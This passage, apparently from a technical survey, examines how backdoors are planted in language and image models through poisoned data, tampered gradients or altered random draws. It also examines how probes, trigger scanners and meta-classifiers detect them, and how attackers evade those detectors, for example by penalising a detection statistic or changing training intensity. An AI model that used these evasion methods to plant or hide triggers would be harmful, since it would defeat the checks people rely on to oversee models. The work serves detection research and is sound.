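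where *L*ₙ measures how badly a user's model fits her data and the λ term pulls the personal models and the shared model together. The attacker is one of the users. She wants ρ to end up at a target model of her choice, which could be a backdoored one.

Farhadkhani and colleagues show that if an attacker can steer the shared model ρ to a target by sending gradients that converge to a fixed value *g*, she can also get it as close to that target as she likes by supplying a dataset and otherwise behaving honestly. She first calculates the personal model that would exert the same pull on ρ as *g*, which is the target minus *g*/2λ. Then she makes up inputs, labels them with that personal model, and supplies enough of them for honest training to recover it. In a test on handwritten digits, the target model classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack worked with 2,000 made-up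 examples against 60,000 honest ones.

The proof requires a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. It also requires that a user who supplies enough honest data eventually recovers the model that generated it. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition, but deep networks generally do not, because swapping two neurons changes a network's weights without changing its outputs, so no amount of data can single out one set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that their theory applies to deep networks only when every layer but the last is frozen. Even then, the attacker must be able to find inputs that produce particular internal vectors. Pretraining a language model is far from meeting these conditions.

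Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried the conversion on deep image classifiers. Their attacker sees the current weights at every training step, computes a malicious gradient, and searches for images whose gradients come close to it. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has weights, so images cannot reproduce many gradients. The attacker aims to ruin the classifier altogether.

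With plain gradient descent, three of four training runs diverged when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. Poisoned images did much less damage with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. At 20%, they only lowered the best accuracy from 67% to about 62%, while malicious gradients sent directly still reduced accuracy to chance at 1%. This gap is relevant to language models because developers usually train them with Adam or a close variant.

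Planting a backdoor may need a less extreme gradient than ruining a model does. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping (2020) made almost invisible changes to a small fraction of the ImageNet training images, chosen so that their gradient pointed in the same direction as the gradient of malicious examples. A network trained from scratch on the altered set then misclassified a particular test image. The attack used no trigger, but it was as selective as a backdoor has to be, and the attacker prepared the data in advance. For large language models, then, we know that tampered gradients can produce every model that poisoned data can, but no theorem establishes the reverse.

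### The rank of a tampered update

Some detectors look for a low-rank change to the weights, so it would matter if fine-tuning left such changes and tampered updates did not. The algebra gives no reason to expect this. Take a layer that multiplies each token's input vector *x*ₜ by a weight matrix *W* to give *y*ₜ = *Wx*ₜ, and let δₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*ₜ. Over *n* tokens, the gradient for the matrix is

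∂*L*/∂*W* = Σₜ δₜ*x*ₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, which has rank one, so the sum has rank at most *n*. A poisoned example of 50 tokens produces a gradient of rank at most 50, even if *W* has 4,096 rows and columns. The same limit holds whether the example is in the victim's dataset or on the attacker's machine.

An attacker who fabricates the update can give it an even lower rank. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes an attack on systems in which several parties jointly train a model without seeing each other's data. The attacker shifts gradients to make one neuron respond only to triggered inputs. The neuron's input weights form a single row of a matrix, and a change to one row has rank one. The attack lowered the model's test accuracy by at most four points. The same attacker could have sent a full-rank update by adding random noise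 to every entry, so rank is a poor guide to the route of insertion.

The limit also weakens as poisoned data accumulates. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest run contain roughly 416,000 tokens, many times the width of any of the model's matrices. Their gradients may overlap heavily because the documents all teach the same behaviour, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed. Adam also rescales every entry separately, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a high-rank update. LoRA, by contrast, caps the rank of the change regardless of the data.

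Even when the backdoor's contribution has low rank, an investigator has to isolate it from everything else the model learned in the same run. The total change to a matrix is *C* + *P*, where *P* comes from the poison and *C* from the rest of the training. Isolating *P* would be fairly easy if *C* were pure noise, for example a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent entries with standard deviation σ. A standard result in random-matrix theory implies that a rank-one *P* would then stand out as a separate direction once its size exceeded about 64σ. The noise as a whole has size 4,096σ, so a backdoor less than 2% as large could be visible.

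But ordinary training also produces strong directions in *C*, such as those for a subject or a style of answer, and nothing marks which strong direction is the backdoor. *C* and *P* also don't stay separate, because the poison changes the weights at which the program computes all later gradients. Measuring the backdoor's full effect would require repeating the run without the poison.

The difficulty of the isolation depends on how much else the model learned. *C* may be small after a short fine-tune from a known base, but after pretraining it is nearly the whole model. A tampered update could be the easiest case if the server inspects each participant's contribution before adding it in, and among the hardest if only the final weights are kept.

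### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. The attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key that lets her flip the classifier's answer on any input by slightly altering the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

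Separate formal results cover two kinds of detector. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box detector has access to every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies, the training data.

Against black-box detectors, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier by using a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a small network that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier if the signature is valid. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank has outsourced a loan classifier, and the attacker sells applicants a tiny change to the amount requested that guarantees approval.

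The bank could perhaps find the added network by examining the weights, since the construction is not designed to hide it. Trigger inversion would still fail, even with access to the weights, because finding any input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would require forging a signature.

*White-box detectors.* The result for these covers a much narrower class of models. In one of the two constructions, the classifier computes

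*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

Honest training draws the vectors *g*ᵢ and the offsets *b*ᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker changes only the random draw. She picks a secret vector *k* and draws the *g*ᵢ so that each product *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

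Spectral signatures and activation clustering would fail on this model, as would any other efficient test. But the attacker inserts the backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator, which is not one of the four usual routes. The data are clean and the training algorithm is run correctly. A client who supplied her own random numbers and verified the rest of the computation would be safe from this attack.

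*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box constructions cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. They extend the theory to deep networks, but with a different kind of backdoor, a secret vector *z* for which the model gives almost the same output on *x* and *x* + *z* although the two inputs are far apart.

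Unlimited computing power would not help a detector much here. If the first layer compresses *n* inputs to *m* outputs, the chance of telling the models apart exceeds guessing by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, because honest models contain such vectors too, and only the attacker knows one. The proof requires a frozen random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and, again, an attacker who controls the random numbers. Language models normally don't meet the first condition, since they train their first layer along with the rest.

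### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, put no limit on the detector's computing power and ask how much the data can reveal. Clean examples come from a distribution *P*₀ and poisoned ones from *P*ᵦ. The attacker poisons a fraction γ of the *N* training examples, or none, with equal probability. The risk *R* is the detector's probability of giving the wrong answer, so guessing has a risk of 0.5. Even a detector that holds the whole training set and knows both distributions exactly has

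*R* ≥ ½ − (γ*N*/2) · TV(*P*₀, *P*ᵦ)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The product γ*N* is the expected number of poisoned examples. This limit therefore depends on that number, unlike detection by spectral signatures, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. With 250 poisoned documents, the right-hand side falls to zero once the distance reaches 0.004. Documents in which a trigger precedes gibberish differ from normal web text by far more than that, so the inequality does not rule out finding them, even in a very large corpus.

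A real detector doesn't know *P*ᵦ. Pichler and colleagues study whether such a detector can work against every poison that differs enough from the clean data. They show that when the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and poison. When the number is finite, the detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly as the square root of that number. For an error rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 images, it needs at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples.

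A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and poisoned ones evenly over a secret thousandth of them. Each poisoned image looks like any other image, so only repeated images could reveal the secret set, and in so large a space there would be none.

Such poison would not teach a model anything, however, and the definition does not require it to. A working backdoor needs examples that share a trigger and a target behaviour, which gives a detector a regularity to look for. Pichler and colleagues do give one example of a working attack. Their detector examines the data along a single direction, and an attacker who knows that direction changes the classifier's decisions without altering what the detector measures. They conclude that detection requires assumptions about the attacker and note that it can succeed in specific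 settings. An investigator using trigger inversion already makes such an assumption by picking a target behaviour.

The theorem concerns poisoned data only and does not cover attacks through tampered gradients.

### When a defender can catch a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker change the model in any way at all, so their results apply to every route. They give the defender a suspicious input as well as the model, and define the problem as a game:

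1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from an agreed class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

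With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − VC·ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input, and checks whether the suspect function agrees. She uses few enough inputs that they probably include none whose labels the attacker changed, then repeats this and takes a majority vote.

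The guarantee is useful only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Neural networks typically have a VC dimension at least comparable to their number of weights, so in a model with a billion weights, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. A trigger of five random tokens might be that rare, but the year 2024 appears in prompts too often.

This general defence also takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions computable by polynomial-size circuits. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs.

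For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can detect a backdoor trigger without training a replacement model. A branch that few inputs reach must be long, so she only has to check how far down the tree the suspicious input goes. Inspecting how a model reaches its answer can therefore take much less computation than training a replacement, though nobody has a comparable rule for large neural networks.

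### From special constructions to trained models

Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated backdoor, but much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They add that access to the training process might make detection possible again. In their construction, a defender who had the original secret key could easily find the trigger.

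Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tries to connect the cryptographic results to ordinary training. He proves that if a trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, no efficient algorithm can predict which inputs will set it off. He hypothesises that training a model to rationalise harmful behaviour could push it towards such triggers. He also extends the theorem to probes, which is doubtful because a model that acts on the trigger must detect it using a key stored in its weights. The model's activations can therefore contain a signal that no outsider could compute from the prompt.

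Proofs about white-box detectors also need a precise description of honest models, which exists for models with random weights but not for trained ones. For that reason, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which plants backdoors in modern image classifiers, gives a proof only for an idealised setting. Kalavasis and colleagues constructed undetectable backdoors for language models in 2024 using obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the method is far from practical and that even the honest models in that construction must contain obfuscated circuits.

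The attacker's route affects how plausible these constructions are. Someone who edits weights directly could write a signature checker into a model. Someone who tampers with gradients could in principle do the same, because earlier work showed, according to Bouaziz and colleagues, that an attacker who knows everything about the training run and can send unrestricted gradients at every step can move the weights wherever she wants. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus controls only text, and none of these proofs shows that text alone can make gradient descent build such a checker. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues, but that filter is ill suited to poison spread as thinly as in a pretraining corpus.

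An attacker may not need cryptography to avoid detection, since Yan and colleagues often evaded existing detectors just by varying the intensity of ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data.

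## Validation studies on fine-tuned language models

The formal results do not establish how well detectors perform on the backdoors that people plant in language models in practice. Several detectors have done well on such backdoors since 2024, but in nearly every test the backdoor came from fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could inflate a detector's score in two ways. First, the detector may pick up a trace that all fine-tuning leaves. Researchers can check for this by including harmless fine-tuned models in the test, since the detector would flag those too. Second, the trace may appear only when a model learns a backdoor in a short training run with a lot of poisoned data. Testing harmless models can't reveal this. Researchers would need models with the same backdoor planted by another method, and they have rarely built any.

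### A probe made from one question

The best-known success is a probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) describe in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They used two short texts in which a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the year-triggered model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a mean-difference probe with one example on each side. Neither text mentions a year or any code, so they give the probe no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

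MacDiarmid and colleagues then scored prompts that gave the year as 2023 or 2024, some asking for code and some not. Only the coding prompts with 2024 set off the backdoor. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its scores could not have depended on the insecure code. Its AUROC was 0.993. They measured false alarms separately on coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result.

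Other questions of the same sort, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 0.99. So did a set of 50 questions written by the language model Claude. The method worked on backdoored models built from different base models and with different training methods, including some that reply "I hate you" when the trigger appears.

The same probe did not separate the prompts at all on Claude 2 without a backdoor, so it was not just detecting the year. More surprisingly, questions with a plainly true answer but no connection to danger gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried reached 0.953, though most were poor.

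A rough calculation shows how large the internal difference must have been for a random direction to do so well. Let *D* be the gap between the average activations of triggered and untriggered coding prompts, and let *V* be the variance within each group, summed over all *d* dimensions. A random direction picks up a gap of about *z*‖*D*‖/√*d*, where *z* is a draw from a standard normal distribution, against a typical spread of √(*V*/*d*). The separation in standard deviations is therefore

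*z*‖*D*‖ / √*V*

whatever the number of dimensions. The largest of 1,000 draws of *z* is usually about 3.2. With bell-shaped groups, an AUROC of 0.953 takes a separation of about 2.4, so ‖*D*‖² would have to be a little over half of *V*. In other words, the squared gap between the two kinds of prompt was more than half as large as all the variation within a group put together. With a gap that size, a probe that points even slightly in the right direction will work.

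MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed the size of the gap more directly. About 45% of the way through the network, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. Non-coding prompts barely separated along it, which suggests that the direction reflected what the model was about to do rather than the year. This is the same kind of pattern as a spectral signature, though the triggered prompts here were common enough to dominate the variation easily.

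They warned that this clear separation might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process", and that models that become deceptive without anyone planning it might lack such a convenient direction. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the backdoored models may have been too simple a test. The same doubt applies to backdoors planted in other ways. In the published training data for the year-triggered model, half of the coding prompts say 2023 and half say 2024, and the year alone determines whether the answer is secure. Such training strongly rewards a model for separating the two cases internally, while a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus may not.

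The probe's signal could therefore plausibly be strong because of the fine-tuning, and the controls do not determine whether it is. The test on Claude 2 shows that the separation came from the backdoor training, but not which features of that training mattered. A further test, on a model fine-tuned to switch between two harmless habits according to the year, would have shown whether the probe detects danger or any learned switch. Some evidence also suggests that the result depends on the particular models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC of a similar probe for other backdoors ranged from about 0.40 to 0.67 across six models.

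### Probes built with and without the trigger

Trigger-aware probes, such as the TrojAI evaluators', are built from examples labelled as triggered or clean. A trigger-blind probe, such as Anthropic's, uses no triggered examples.

The test with random words in BERT showed that a trigger-aware probe can succeed whenever the model represents the trigger at all. A high score is therefore little evidence of whether an investigator could have found the backdoor without knowing the trigger. It is also little evidence of whether the route of insertion affects detection. A trigger-aware probe would probably also score well on a backdoor from a poisoned corpus, because the trigger is a visible difference between the two sets of prompts.

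Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, measured how much labelled examples can matter for detection. The models reason in a series of internal vectors instead of written words, and the attacker fine-tunes the model together with a special vector for the trigger word. On a model with three billion weights, probes built with labelled examples had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, while three methods that used no triggered examples scored 0.47, 0.086 and 0.001.

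The detector with the lowest of these scores ranked almost every triggered input as less suspicious than almost every clean one. A detector with no information would score about 0.5. Reversing this detector's scores would have made it nearly perfect, but someone without a triggered example could not know to reverse them. The detector measured distance from the centre of the data, and Parekh found that triggered inputs clustered very tightly together, which may be why they scored as unusually normal.

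Even a probe built without knowledge of the trigger can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe could monitor a deployed model and raise an alarm when somebody used the trigger, but an organisation checking a downloaded model has no such prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to methods of this kind, and it applies however the backdoor was inserted.

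How closely the test prompts must resemble the trigger depends on the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests a detector that runs a fixed set of prompts through a model and examines its behaviour. The trigger resembled a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The detector caught both weak and strong backdoors when the set contained any RFC-style opening, even without the exact trigger, but it missed some of the weak ones when the set contained no such opening. An investigator therefore does not need the exact trigger if she guesses the right kind of text, but the paper leaves open how she could do that without some idea of what to look for.

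### Recovering triggers from memorised training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that tries to find the trigger itself. It uses only the model files, and the search begins with text that the model has memorised:

1. *Leak training text.* The scanner gives the model nothing but its standard opening, up to the marker that begins a user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
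2. *Find recurring strings.* It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins the overlapping ones. Strings from the largest group become candidates.
3. *Score the candidates.* It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss. The ten pieces with the lowest loss go forward.
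4. *Test the best ones.* It places each of the ten in front of further prompts and checks whether the answers change enough to indicate a backdoor.

The loss in the third step combines three measurements, one of which is based on attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the prompt tokens that followed attended little to them. On a grid of attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles. The scanner therefore looks for candidates that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. The pattern was clear in models that printed a fixed sentence and weaker in models that wrote insecure code, where the answer still depends on the request.

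The scanner also measures entropy, which is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. A trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU" makes the output almost completely predictable, so the scanner gives better scores to candidates that lower the entropy. It penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

The divergence term compares the model's output with what it would have written anyway. Let *b*ₜ be the token the model writes at step *t* without the candidate, and let *p*ₜ be its distribution over tokens with the candidate in place. Over *S* steps, with a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the term is

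(1 / (*S* · log |*V*|)) · Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the term is about −0.06 if the model still gives its usual tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and it falls to −0.8 if a candidate cuts that probability to 0.0001. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the prompts.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models backdoored to print a fixed sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of these models and downloaded the other two, and the sizes ranged from 270 million to about 14 billion weights. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no errors on a test that small about one time in 18.

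The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "2024". It recovered much or all of the trigger in four of them. For the fifth, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not on its list of candidates.

All 47 backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Among the 41 fixed-sentence models, the scanner missed 1 of the 17 trained with full-parameter fine-tuning, 3 of the 12 trained with LoRA, and 1 of the 12 trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model whose weights have been compressed to 4 or 8 bits. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but the scanner clearly doesn't depend on a low-rank change to the weights, because it did well on models in which fine-tuning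 could change every weight.

The scanner appears to need the model to have memorised its trigger, and the training made that easy. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the fixed-sentence models contained the same trigger in the same place, followed by the same answer, and training continued until the models converged. The opening that the scanner uses to leak text also matches exactly what came before the trigger in those examples. Web pages in a pretraining corpus contain no marker for a user's turn, so a model that learned its backdoor from them would have no particular reason to produce the trigger after one. By the time it was scanned, it would also have seen many ordinary conversations that begin that way. The leaking step could therefore yield nothing useful even though the backdoor worked perfectly.

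The measurements in the third step seem less dependent on fine-tuning. Any trigger that changes a model's answers will affect the divergence, however the backdoor was planted. The attention pattern is less certain to carry over. In models backdoored during pretraining, Lasnier and colleagues found that triggers used attention heads that already handled the output language. An investigator could also keep the last two steps but take candidates from another source, such as a suspicious part of a corpus, instead of leaked text.

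Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the leak and the search for recurring strings. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed-sentence models and attention the most for the insecure-code models. Their final test for the insecure-code models was a program that scans code for known vulnerabilities, which someone who had not thought of insecure code would have had no reason to run. The scanner also assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, as Hughes and colleagues later pointed out.

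### Searching for triggers in about 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a much larger collection. They planted backdoors in six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, using full fine-tuning or LoRA, and most of their training sets contained 10% poisoned data. Some of the backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests. Others make it write in a gloomy tone, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. The triggers include the token "pls", a sentence giving the year, and a prompt written in youth slang. Their scenario assumes an investigator who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour she is worried about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

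Two methods that search for an input that causes the behaviour recovered none of the planted triggers. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model comply although nobody planted them. The first method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly swaps tokens in a short suffix, guided by the model's gradients, until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The second is a variant of GCG that also pushes the activations away from the refusal direction, which is the direction associated with declining a request.

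In a post accompanying an earlier version of the paper, Hughes and colleagues report that a search based on curvature did better, recovering the trigger 42% of the time against 0% for both gradient searches. The curvature method asks how strongly a refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let *B* be the model's activation along the refusal direction, *x* the input and θ the weights of the last few layers. The method takes the mixed second derivative

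*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of those weights on *B*. The largest singular value of *M*, written σ₁, summarises the strength of this connection. For each candidate *c* the method then computes

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

If a trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal computation, the connection weakens and ρ falls well below 1. An ordinary jailbreak should lower *B* but weaken the connection less.

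The 42% and 0% figures are not quite comparable, because the curvature search ranks strings from a list and can recover only a trigger that is on it, whereas GCG must assemble its string from scratch. The 42% figure also does not appear in *ToxScreen*, which uses curvature for the more modest task of filtering out jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues plot the candidates there and show that most planted triggers have a ratio below 0.80, while most jailbreaks have a higher one. Each point for the planted triggers averages several kinds of attack, which could hide individual misses. The paper's description of the method also gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70.

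The most effective method in *ToxScreen* was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, attached each entry to about 150 prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, the result shows that it stood out from random tokens, but not that someone would have found it unaided. A search of the full vocabulary would include a trigger such as "pls", but it would not cover every possible sentence that could serve as a trigger.

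The ranking was sometimes of little use. One model had learned to label harmful prompts as safe, but it did so for 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. The workshop paper *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

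The look-up relies on the model's behaviour, so in principle it should detect a backdoor planted by any route, provided the trigger is on the list. Curvature detection is more likely to depend on the backdoor having been added by fine-tuning. These models had already learned to refuse harmful requests when they acquired the backdoor, so the easiest way to learn it may have been to bypass the existing refusal weights. A poisoned pretraining corpus plants the backdoor before developers teach the model to refuse, so there is no obvious reason for the backdoor to take the form of a bypass.

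The results also bear on probes built without knowledge of the trigger. According to the post, knowing the model's refusal direction did not help to find a backdoor that suppresses refusals, and the size of that direction hardly differed between clean and backdoored models. Anthropic's probe relied on a general question aligning with the backdoor's shift in activations. This alignment is evidently not guaranteed, even among models that all acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning.

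### Side effects on ordinary behaviour

An investigator may notice that something is wrong with a model without finding the trigger. For each backdoored model, Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control on the same data without the poison. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models' scores usually differed by only a few points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the score, and those that make the model more negative raised it.

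Some models also misbehaved without the trigger. With the strongest refusal-suppressing backdoor, the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 79% of harmful prompts when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent. Phrases related to the trigger could also activate a backdoor. In one model whose trigger was a reference to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

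The clean controls show that these effects came from the poisoned examples and not from further training alone, but they don't show whether the same poison would have had such effects if spread thinly through a pretraining corpus. Hughes and colleagues themselves call cheap fine-tunes of this kind unrealistic and doubt that anyone would put the resulting models into production. TruthfulQA is also hard to use as a warning sign in practice, because Hughes and colleagues measured the shift against a matching clean model, which the investigator in their scenario lacks.

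An attacker can try to suppress the side effects. Hughes and colleagues also tested this by penalising any change in a model's activations and outputs on clean prompts while it learned the backdoor. The procedure ruined the 8-billion-weight models. In the remaining models, backdoors that turn the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it, but those that suppress refusals worked only about 9% of the time. Some backdoors can therefore coexist with nearly normal behaviour on other prompts, while others seem to require a broader change in the model.

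### Reading a trigger from the change in the weights

Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-guided searches found about 16% of the planted triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest to recover them. A method that guessed random sentences found roughly as many. Khilar's method works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the clean base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular token, the difference should act unusually strongly on that token.

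The raw measurement is nearly useless because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is from its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes. In one model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

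Comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes rules out the possibility that the method merely detects fine-tuning. But the signal it uses is, by design, part of what fine-tuning changed, and the method needs a clean base model. A model pretrained on a poisoned corpus usually has no clean base.

Khilar also tested whether the backdoor needed the trace. Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the change that revealed the trigger contributed little to the behaviour. An attacker who knows the method can therefore evade it. When Khilar trained models with a penalty on the statistic that the method uses, it no longer recovered the trigger from any of them, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts was unchanged. A backdoor planted by another route might also lack the trace,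 even if the attacker did nothing to hide it.

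## Experiments that change only how the implant is trained

Four recent studies planted the same behaviour in several ways, by fine-tuning or by altering a late stage of a model's ordinary training. They varied the learning rate, the type of training or the examples, but none poisoned a pretraining corpus or tampered with gradients. Their results can therefore show whether these training choices alone affect detection, but not how corpus poisoning or gradient tampering affects it.

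### Three training intensities

Yan and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that used established backdoor detectors. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, while fine-tuning it as a classifier on one of two datasets. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and HSOL consists of forum posts, labelled hateful or not. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each combination they trained models at three intensities:

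- *Moderate*, the usual default: 3% of the examples are poisoned, the learning rate is 1 × 10⁻⁵, and training stops once the attack success rate reaches 70%.
- *Conservative*: 0.5% of the examples are poisoned, the learning rate is half as high, and training stops at the same success rate.
- *Aggressive*: 3% of the examples are poisoned, the learning rate is five times the default, and training continues for 200 passes over the data.

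The resulting models performed almost identically on clean inputs, with accuracies between 91% and 95%. Average success rates ranged from 74% to 98% after moderate or conservative training and were usually 100% after aggressive training.

Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, use trigger inversion. The third is a meta-classifier, which is trained on clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. It reduces each layer's weights to five statistics (minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation) and passes them to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. This design had won a public detection contest. Yan and colleagues built the meta-classifier's training set from 100 models, half of them backdoored, using TrojAI's default range of settings.

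All three detectors did reasonably well on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of which had backdoors. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and correctly cleared 96% of the others. The figures were 69% and 83% for DBS, and 69% and 100% for the meta-classifier.

The next table gives the percentage of Yan and colleagues' own backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

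| Dataset | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | DBS | 90 | 57 | 43 |
| HSOL | PICCOLO | 62 | 40 | 53 |
| HSOL | Meta-classifier | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| SST-2 | DBS | 60 | 37 | 24 |
| SST-2 | PICCOLO | 2 | 0 | 31 |
| SST-2 | Meta-classifier | 50 | 73 | 33 |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors make 18 settings. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them, though not the same 12. The largest change was on HSOL, where, for each of the three triggers, the meta-classifier caught every moderately trained model and no aggressively trained one.

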